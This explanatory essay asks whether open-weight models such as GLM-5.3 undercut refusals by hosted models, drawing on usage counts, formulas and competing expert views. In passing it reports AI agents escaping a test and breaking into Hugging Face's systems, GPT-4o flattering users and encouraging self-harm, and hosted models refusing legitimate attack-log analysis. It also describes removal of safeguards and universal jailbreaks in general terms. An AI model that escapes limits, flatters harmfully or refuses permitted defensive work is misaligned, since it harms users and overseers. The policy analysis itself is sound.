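# Which harmful uses of AI have open-weight substitutes, and where refusals by hosted models still matter

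## What it takes for an open model to replace a hosted one

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. The download consists of the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's website or programming interface. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have also published weights.

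Hosted models refuse many requests for help with crime or violence. A person who is refused can give up or take the request to an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody is watching. Whether the refusal prevents harm depends on how good the open-weight model is at the task and how many people bother to switch.

It also depends on what the person could have done without any model. Uplift is how much further someone gets towards a harmful goal with a model than with search engines, books and ordinary software. A model that repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Marginal risk is a related measure with a stricter baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as the risk a model adds to what is already available, including other models.

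### Which protections survive the release of weights

Developers protect a hosted model in two layers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, so its effects are in the weights. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, identity checks, and bans. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell which layer produced it. This matters for open models because people who download the weights get only the first layer.

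*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that a developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. The developer also can't monitor or ban people who run private copies, because those copies aren't tied to accounts. Nor can it recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

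A freshly downloaded open model still refuses harmful requests, but a user can remove its refusal training. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make the work onerous.

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. This protection is harder to strip out, because anyone who wants the knowledge in the model must add it, which takes suitable data and some skill. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can give durable protection, while filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity does not, and they cite one attempt on gpt-oss that had no useful effect. Data filtering may therefore help against harms that need specialist knowledge, but it offers little against harms that need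 only fluent prose, which any useful language model can write.

### Four conditions, and what GLM-5.3 costs to run

An open-weight model is a substitute, for a given harm, if it gives about the same uplift as the best hosted model would if it did not refuse. Four conditions must all hold for the same copy of the same model. The model must be capable enough for the task. Its refusals must be absent or removable. The user must be able to afford the hardware or find an outside company that will run the model cheaply. Finally, nobody who could intervene can be monitoring the use effectively.

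GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, meets the first condition for a wide range of tasks. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 88.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 trails both, with 66.9 against 69.7 for Claude Fable 5 and 72.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

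The obstacle to running GLM-5.3 locally is its size. A computer needs to hold its 753 billion parameters in fast memory to produce answers at a tolerable speed. According to the file sizes listed in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the uncompressed model takes 1,508 gigabytes, while a good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory. Compression shrinks the model by storing each parameter less precisely. A copy at about four bits per parameter takes 467 gigabytes and just fits into an Apple Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. The smallest copy takes 217 gigabytes, but its quality is clearly lower. *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally*, a guide that accompanies one set of compressed copies, warns that even the four-bit version needs a large-memory server or several graphics processors, and rules out laptops and most workstations.

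These compressed copies are still usable. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, ran its smallest copy of GLM-5.2, the predecessor on the same base model, on a single Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5* reports a speed of about 21.6 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the machine writes faster than most people read.

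Z.ai also publishes a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters. A three-bit copy takes 120 gigabytes and fits on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Compression also lowers this model's accuracy, from about 95% for a 292-gigabyte copy to about 82% for the 120-gigabyte one, according to Unsloth. Users seem to prefer a model they can run. By 2 September 2026, people had downloaded the Flash model 441,348 times and the full one 94,403 times, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze.

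Most people who want to use GLM-5.3 don't need their own hardware, because other companies run it for them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to these hosts, listed 35 of them (*Z.ai*, 2026). The most common price was $1.40 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.40 per million received. At that price, sending 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and getting 20,000 back costs roughly 23 cents.

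Outside hosting solves the problem of cost, but the hosts on that list offer the model as Z.ai published it, with its refusal training intact. Every request also passes through the host's machines, so the host can log requests and close accounts if it chooses. Z.ai's licence puts little pressure on hosts to do so. According to noze, only those whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use. A person who wants the full model with no refusals and no host able to see the requests must therefore buy or rent a very large machine and find or make a modified copy.

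Cornelißen infers from the cost of the hardware that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than headlines suggested, since anyone with that kind of machine could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This is a fair point about money, but a hosted model can still refuse a paying customer's request, and Cornelißen grants that avoiding such blocks is what a person gains by running the model at home.

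### How many models without refusals are in circulation

Few people need to remove refusals themselves, because others have already published models with the refusals removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company found 17,727 candidates and linked 12,360 of them to the removal of safeguards. Those 12,360 included 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models made to run on ordinary consumer hardware, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets.

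Production of modified models has sped up sharply. Until late 2025, the work took some knowledge of how language models function internally, and producers released about 89 original ones a month. Then a free tool automated the work, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public radio report, later counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face modified by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts can't be combined because they cover different dates and the second leaves out other methods.

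Taking such models down has limited effect. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly held by people other than its maker. One large redistributor that had published 936 copies no longer has an account on Hugging Face, but those copies still exist elsewhere, according to 10a Labs.

These counts may overstate the number of distinct models, because they are counts of repositories (the site's term for a published folder of files) and several repositories may hold the same weights in different formats. They also leave out other download sites and private collections, which would raise the total. A language model sorted the repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand. The counts don't show who uses the models or for what. The closest evidence on use is a set of 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that build on or recommend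 such models. 10a Labs classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

For substitution, the size of the modified models and how fully their refusals were removed matter more than the totals. In the same work, 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop and at most about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. Modified models are therefore most plentiful where ability is lowest. Refusals are also often removed only in part. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so roughly a quarter still met with some refusal.

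Paid services narrow the gap between the second condition and the third. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to models with their refusals removed, including a modified version of a small, older GLM model. Prices start at $0.20 per million input tokens. If a model of that class can do the task, substituting it for a hosted model costs almost nothing.

### How much harm one refusal averts

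A short formula combines ability and switching. Suppose a group of people ask a hosted model for help with the same harmful project. Let H_c be the harm that the hosted model would enable if it helped them all, and H_o the harm that the best open-weight model would enable if they all used it instead. Both count only harm beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools would enable. Let s be the share of refused users who switch to the open-weight model.

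If the hosted model helps, the harm is H_c. If it refuses, the share s goes to the open-weight model and causes s·H_o, and the others drop the project. The refusal therefore averts the difference:

harm averted = H_c − s·H_o

Adding and subtracting s·H_c gives the same quantity in a more useful form:

harm averted = (1 − s)·H_c + s·(H_c − H_o)

The first term is the harm that users who give up would have caused. The second is the harm avoided because users who switch get weaker help than the hosted model would have given. Its bracket, H_c − H_o, reflects the closed advantage, which is the uplift that hosted models could give and no open-weight model yet can. If the open model is a perfect substitute, the second term is zero and the refusal prevents harm only when users give up.

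Two cases with invented numbers show how much the result depends on that bracket. In both, H_c is 10 and nine users in ten switch, so s is 0.9. The open-weight model is nearly as good as the hosted one in the first case (H_o = 9) and much weaker in the second (H_o = 4).

| Invented example, H_c = 10, s = 0.9 | H_o = 9 | H_o = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Averted because users give up: (1 − s)·H_c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
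| Averted because users get weaker help: s·(H_c − H_o) | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Total harm averted | 1.9 | 6.4 |

In both columns, nine in ten users evade the refusal by switching models, but the refusal averts 19% of the harm in one column and 64% in the other. Refusals can therefore be useful even when most users switch. They can also be useful when the open-weight model is good, if few people go to the trouble of using it. With H_o at 9 and s at 0.2, the refusal averts 8.2 of the 10 units of harm.

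The calculation assumes that users can't get past a hosted model's refusal, but in practice they sometimes can. WYSU notes that users can use clever phrasing to get chatbots to comply, and that people have used popular ones to plan mass violence. If three users in ten got past the refusal, again an invented figure, the totals in the table would shrink by three tenths, to about 1.3 and 4.5. System-level safeguards, such as a classifier or a ban, can stop a user whom refusal training alone would not.

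It also assumes that users who do not switch give up. Some will try a second hosted model with laxer rules or find a human accomplice. When that gets them further than ordinary tools would, the first term is too high.

The people who give up are also probably not typical, because switching takes effort and the most determined and skilled users are the most likely to make it. Suppose the tenth who give up would have caused only 2% of the harm. Measured by harm, s is then 0.98 instead of 0.9. The total falls by more than a third, to about 1.2, in the case with the good open-weight model, but only slightly, to about 6.1, in the other. Harm averted through weaker help is the more reliable of the two sources of value, because it does not depend on the intentions of the people who give up.

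H_o can also exceed H_c. If an open model were better at some task than any hosted one, a refusal could increase harm by sending users to the stronger tool. The formula covers only harm, so the burden of refusals on people with legitimate reasons to ask has to be counted separately.

### The general lag, and why it cannot settle the matter

The most common evidence of how far H_o falls short of H_c is the lag between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The research institute Epoch AI measures this lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2023 the lag had averaged about three months and the gap in scores about 7 points, with wide uncertainty ranges of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. The gap also varied considerably over time. In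 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points. That is about the difference in points between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag grows to six months.

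The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because it is within the error of the older estimate and the method changed slightly in between. There are stronger reasons to think both figures are too low, and Epoch AI gives two. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, which suggests that their makers tune them more to the public tests. The leading closed developers also do not always release their most capable models. This second reason matters less for refusals than for forecasts, because a model that nobody outside the company can use has no outside users to refuse.

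More recent estimates are in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 5 points on the Epoch index on 1 September 2026, though that is a single day and the gap changes with every major release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead counts the days since closed models first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, it placed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. At the end of 2026, open models generally lagged by roughly three to six months.

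Estimating the harm a refusal averts from this lag takes several more steps, and the results differ by harm. The lag is a length of time, but the formula uses a difference in harm. If models from 2024 could already do a task, both open and hosted models have long been good enough for it, and a four-month lead adds little. If only the newest hosted models can do it, that lead may be their entire advantage while it lasts. Mozilla finds this pattern in ordinary work, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Either kind of model is good enough for tasks that would take a person under eight hours, and the closed models' lead shows on tasks that would take eight to twelve.

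The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026, compared with four months on the general index. A general index can rise because models have become better at mathematics, which does not help someone commit blackmail. A benchmark score is also not the same as uplift, because a model may answer exam questions on a subject very well and still be of little use to a novice who has to do the work by hand.

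The effective lag also depends on which copy of a model a person uses. Published scores usually come from the full model running on server hardware. Someone who wants privacy and no refusals may be running a heavily compressed version or a much smaller model, in which case the effective lag is longer than the published one by an amount that depends on the person's money and skill. The remaining quantity, s, is a fact about people, so testing models cannot measure it.

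## The competing views on whether refusals still matter

In July 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Dozens of companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

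Hardly anyone argues for banning open models, although the letter made the dispute look like one between their supporters and opponents. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who was leading the opposition and found that nobody admitted to it. The disagreement about refusals is narrower. Some people think that restricting hosted models no longer keeps dangerous abilities from attackers and mostly hinders everyone else. Others think that refusals still prevent harm in areas where hosted models are ahead, and that every strong open release leaves fewer of those areas. A group of academics thinks the answer depends on the kind of misuse and has proposed a method for working it out. Several researchers add that open-weight substitutes exist only because developers decide to publish them. Most of the examples come from hacking, the subject of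 the year's loudest arguments, and do not always apply to other harms.

### Restrictions burden defenders more than attackers

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced tools for cyber defence, and that a few closed-model providers should not control those tools (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). It was responding to Anthropic, which in April had announced Claude Mythos, a hosted model so good at breaking into software that only vetted organisations could use it. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and to provide GLM-5.3 for defensive work.

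Z.ai's argument is about who gets the tools, and the company did not claim that safeguards are useless. It held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

Supporters of open models often point to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that Hugging Face's staff asked a commercially hosted model to analyze the attack logs, but it refused on safety grounds. They switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, so that no stolen credentials or attacker data went to an outside company. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, draws the general lesson that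 the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, as paraphrased in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The episode is good evidence that hosted models refuse people they should help. A log of an attack looks much like a plan for one, and a model that sees only the text has little basis for telling them apart. The episode is weaker evidence for Delangue's larger claim, because Hugging Face is a company of AI engineers with its own hardware. A hospital or town council that met the same refusal would have had more trouble setting up a model of that size during an emergency. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, calls the claim overstated for a similar reason, which is that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

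Another remedy does not involve open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for access to their most capable hacking models. Registration helps those that signed up before they were attacked, but it does less for the startups and independent researchers Joshua Saxe worries about in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Saxe, a security researcher who started the team at Meta that tests models for advanced hacking skills, argues that tighter guardrails, including passing security questions to weaker models, limit what these groups can build for defenders.

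Ng thinks models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to hurt someone or for clearly criminal acts. But Ng compares models to hammers, arguing that developers can do only so much to make them safe and should worry more about how people use them.

The title of Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) comes closest to stating outright that restriction has stopped working. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users.

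In the copy of the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories argue instead that open weights create competition, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI, and that they free customers from dependence on a single provider. Alexander describes the same idea as a choice between free yeomen and corporate serfs. These points concern what would be lost by restricting open models to keep refusals effective, not whether a refusal stops an attacker.

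### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the most testable version of the case. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert argued that the new fears resembled those about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which had passed. Lambert guessed that serving a model with 8 trillion parameters would take around 100 top-end Nvidia chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. Lambert also called it "a total blessing" that open developers needed 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory could do, but conceded that hacking might turn out to be a red line that makes the release of text models above some level of ability "morally grey".

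By the end of the summer, both supports were weaker. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after the Mythos announcement, and the model was less than a tenth of the size Lambert had guessed. Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people had feared. But because the model had been public for over a month with little visible change in the world, Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself as an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected a clear rise in security incidents and thought a leak would have been bad for society, but described the result as closer to "an acceleration than a step change in risk". In Lambert's view, people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

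After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October 2026, Lambert reprinted the passage on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and partly revised it. Lambert, who is no cyber expert by the post's own account, still largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it". Lambert concedes that "fine" now seems the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, at least to readers who had not expected a turbulent period. Lambert also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted an unstable era without predicting collapse. The post still distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from a situation in which "public infrastructure is actually going down", and Lambert thinks only the first has happened. Lambert also notes that finding a way into a program is one of several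 steps in a real attack.

The original argument relied too much on a single month with few reported intrusions. Intrusions take time to prepare, and victims often discover them late. The October disclosures don't clearly support the opposite view either, because a disclosure shows that somebody, often a defender, found a flaw, but it doesn't show which kind of model helped.

If either Uren or Lambert is right, refusals avert little harm, but for different reasons. Uren argues that attackers can get the ability elsewhere, so H_o is close to H_c in the formula for harm averted. Lambert argues that H_c was smaller than people feared, because many steps have to succeed between discovering a flaw and causing a disaster. Unlike Lambert's reason, Uren's would apply just as strongly to a truly catastrophic ability.

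### Refusals matter wherever hosted models lead

Anthropic agrees with Lambert on the facts about GLM-5.3 but disagrees on what they mean. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic limited access to Mythos to give trusted defenders a head start, and that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They write that models of similar ability to Mythos "have now arrived". They object that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques overcame in most of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They conclude that the release "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do, but concede that defenders gain as well.

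Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product alongside Z.ai's. The comparison also matters less than it seems for people who download the weights, since they can remove the refusals altogether. It matters more for people who use GLM-5.3 through an outside host, where the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model may be the only safeguard.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's policy in July 2026. He denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argues that forbidding Americans from using Chinese models would not help, because bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Anthropic instead asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed,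 and for controls on chips and on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers.

Amodei's strongest argument answers Delangue directly and comes from biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. Supporters of open models tend to assume instead that defenders will come out ahead if they have the same model as attackers. A software company can release a fix overnight, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. Amodei does not claim to have shown that biology works this way, and thinks tests should settle the question before a model is released.

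OpenAI holds a mixed position. It signed the letter in defence of open weights. But on 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open-weight models that rival the best closed ones at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a forecast about threats rather than a call to stop releases, and the proposals in OpenAI's later policy paper do not depend on stopping them. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair software before offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to place security duties on developers, on users and on the services that host and run models.

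Anthropic wrote in September that comparable models had already arrived, while OpenAI wrote three weeks later that there was still time before they did. They may both be partly right, because GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos at finding flaws but remained well behind at turning them into working attacks. A refusal can therefore lose most of its value for one step of a crime and keep much of it for the next.

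The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that the testers could not finish the benchmark. Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly less capable model that is willing to do anything may be more dangerous. Users can still get around the refusals of hosted models. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike developers of open-weight models, however, xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once.

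### What attackers gain from privacy

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that the danger comes from attackers being able to use a top model without a developer logging their activity. Before GLM-5.2, attackers who wanted a top model had to use a hosted one. They could open fake accounts and persuade the model to help, but the developer logged everything they typed, and those logs would expose their methods, goals and targets if someone later discovered the operation. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where a guard may be watching any inmate at any time, and suggests that the risk of exposure had kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously.

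GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Saxe describes it as the first open-weight model that users widely accepted as able to work through long technical tasks by itself, and notes that a criminal group could run it on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expects a black market to grow around it, in which some criminals run unrestricted models and sell access to others, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. Fraudsters and ransomware gangs would benefit as well as states.

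This part of the argument supports people who worry about open releases. The conclusion that Saxe draws from it does not fit them so well. Saxe thinks policymakers had it backwards when they restricted Mythos, a model that ran on watched servers, while near-equivalents spread unwatched. Defenders should get the best models quickly, "even if that sometimes means attackers reach closed, API-gated frontier models too". (An API is a programming interface.)

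The reasoning exposes a gap in the formula for harm averted, which includes what a user achieves but not what investigators learn. An attacker on a hosted service leaves a trail, which ends if a refusal leads them to switch to a private copy of an open-weight model. If that model is almost as good, the refusal may protect nobody and deprive investigators of evidence. In such a case, quietly monitoring the attacker and then banning them could do more good, but only if the developer examines its logs and acts before the damage occurs. Monitoring would still be the wrong choice for harms so severe that even one success is unacceptable.

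### Judging each harm by its marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step framework for moving the dispute from open models in general to particular misuses. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and the paper defines them as open if their weights are public.

1. Identify the threat. An analyst names the misuse, the people likely to commit it, the resources they have and the way they would go about it.
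2. Measure the existing risk. This is the harm that people already do in this way without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters, criminal law or the moderation of social media.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks what open models add, compared both with older technology such as the internet and with closed models.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, with new measures or stronger versions of old ones.
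6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that people who disagree can see where they part.

Spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to one victim, shows why the fourth step is hard. An earlier study found that language models could help write these messages in large numbers. In a discussion of the paper on the site AI as Normal Technology, its authors replied that this was evidence about writing the messages, not evidence of harm. They said nobody had shown that the messages got past spam filters and operating system protections, or that open models made matters worse than closed ones did.

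The authors reviewed one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which of six steps it had completed. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six. The studies of phishing, disinformation, hacking and biological weapons offered no adequate evidence on the fourth step, and those of voice cloning and of sexual images made without consent offered some. The authors noted that language models could produce information about biological weapons that was already widely available on the internet.

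They also assessed two cases themselves. For finding software flaws automatically, they judged that open models added little risk at the time. Attackers and defenders had long used fuzzing tools, which feed software large amounts of odd input until something breaks, and these had mostly helped defenders. For sexual images made without consent, they found that open models already added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to identify.

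Some readers took "marginal risk" to mean a small risk. The authors replied that it meant risk compared with the alternatives. The confusion also extended to the evidence, because a finding of insufficient evidence can mean either that researchers looked and found little or that nobody had looked properly. Most of the gaps in the 2024 review were of the second kind, so they show that the case against open models was unproven, not that the models were safe.

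In the discussion of phishing, the authors argued that no closed model could be prevented from writing phishing messages, because the text is harmless and only the link or attachment is malicious. A model that refused every persuasive personal message would constantly fail marketers. A reader objected that a closed service has more information than a single message, including who is logged in, what else they have asked for, and how their behaviour compares with that of other users. The authors are right about refusal training, which works on the content of a request, but system-level safeguards can also work on the pattern of an account's activity, as the reader pointed out.

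A verdict reached in this way can also become outdated. The 2024 judgement on software flaws compared open models with fuzzing tools. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than a hundred contributors, stated that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. This calls for a new assessment using the same six steps, but does not show that the first was wrong.

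### How small steps can add up

The most serious objection to the marginal risk test is that small increases in risk compound when the test is applied repeatedly. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already available. If seven developers in turn each release a model that adds exactly 10%, every release passes the test, but the total risk grows by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95. These numbers are invented, but risk can compound this way whenever each release raises the baseline for the next.

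OpenAI's 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss shows how such a baseline works in practice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed the release for extra tests, retrained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. They call the approach sensible on its face but object that it rests on "a moving target" and on internal rules that no outsider checks. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. By then, gpt-oss and any danger it added had also become part of the baseline that the next developer could use.

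The framework of Kapoor and colleagues is less exposed to this than the shorthand version that developers use. Their second step asks about the risk in a world without open models, so earlier open releases do not automatically raise the baseline. But their fourth step compares open models with closed ones, which also improve, and the result depends on which closed model the analyst has in mind. An open model adds no risk compared with an equally capable hosted model stripped of its safeguards, but it may add a great deal compared with the hosted model available to the public, which refuses harmful requests and whose provider logs use and bans abusers.

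The same reasoning can also be circular. An open-weight developer may say that its release changes little because people can trick hosted models into helping. A hosted developer may then relax its refusals because the open model will help anyway. Each claim can be true when it is made, but acting on both removes both protections. Measuring uplift against a baseline that doesn't change with each release would show the total uplift. Analysts would need to report this total alongside the marginal figure, which is still the right measure of what a single decision changes.

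### The substitute is also a matter of choice

Özcan and colleagues start with the decision to release weights, whereas the arguments so far mostly treat open models as a fact to which hosted developers must adjust. Whether the public gets a set of weights "rests solely on the judgment of their developers", who follow no shared standard. Those developers could decide differently by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data, delaying a release while defenders prepare, or holding back the most capable versions.

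Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. They also want developers to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, since criminals will have that version. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions and only verified users can obtain some weights. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the details.

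Z.ai's two-week delay is a modest example of such a choice. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had before publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Still, the delay was short compared with the general lag of several months, and the system-level safeguards Z.ai announced apply only to its own service.

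Restraint by a single developer may also achieve little, because an attacker will pick the best open model available. The value of H_o therefore depends on the most capable developer willing to publish, however careful the others are. If one company filters its data and an equally capable rival does not, the first has given something up and changed very little. Restraint has much more effect when it comes from a developer that leads the open field, as Z.ai and Moonshot did in 2026, or from a group of developers or governments acting together, than when it comes from a mid-ranked company. Lambert similarly argues that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would take its place.

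Alexander expects governments to make the choice eventually, but late. Voters dislike paying to prevent a disaster and demand drastic action after the first one, so a costly hack or a small AI-assisted attack will probably lead to a ban long before anything worse becomes routine. Alexander therefore prefers not to campaign for restrictions now. He acknowledges that the main weakness of this argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that uplift may go from slight to enormous without an attack in between. A second weakness is that a ban cannot retrieve copies of models already released, so the warning has to come before the models in circulation are too dangerous to tolerate.

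### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether open models can already do the task in question. Uren thinks they can for hacking. Anthropic thinks they now can for much of it and fears that biology will follow. Test results only weeks apart have supported different answers. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 attack-building tasks in July 2026, it never reached the most severe outcome, which the best closed models with their safeguards off reached 20 times on average. The next month, GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same kind of test. Nobody on any side doubts, however, that open models are good enough to write a threatening message.

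People also disagree about how long the lag lasts and whether it leaves enough time to respond. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months across different abilities. Alexander thinks about six months is enough to issue a warning and plan a response. Papadatos doubts that slow institutions can keep pace, and Amodei's comparison with vaccines implies that even a year would be too short in biology. The same lag can therefore give a browser maker enough time to respond but be too short to help a health ministry.

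The least studied question is whether refused users switch to open-weight models. Hugging Face did so at once, but its staff had an emergency, the skill to run a large model and nothing to hide. Saxe predicts that criminals will follow as a black market makes switching easy. One reader of Saxe's article was surprised that malicious users weren't already using DeepSeek's V4 models more, and guessed that big models were still hard to run and that outside hosts might be monitoring users. This is one stranger's anecdote, but none of the better-known participants offers a count either. Those who call refusals futile assume that nearly everyone who matters will switch, while those who defend them assume that many won't bother or will end up with something worse. The answer probably differs between a full-time ransomware gang and a teenager acting on an impulse to humiliate a classmate.

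## Harassment, scams and propaganda

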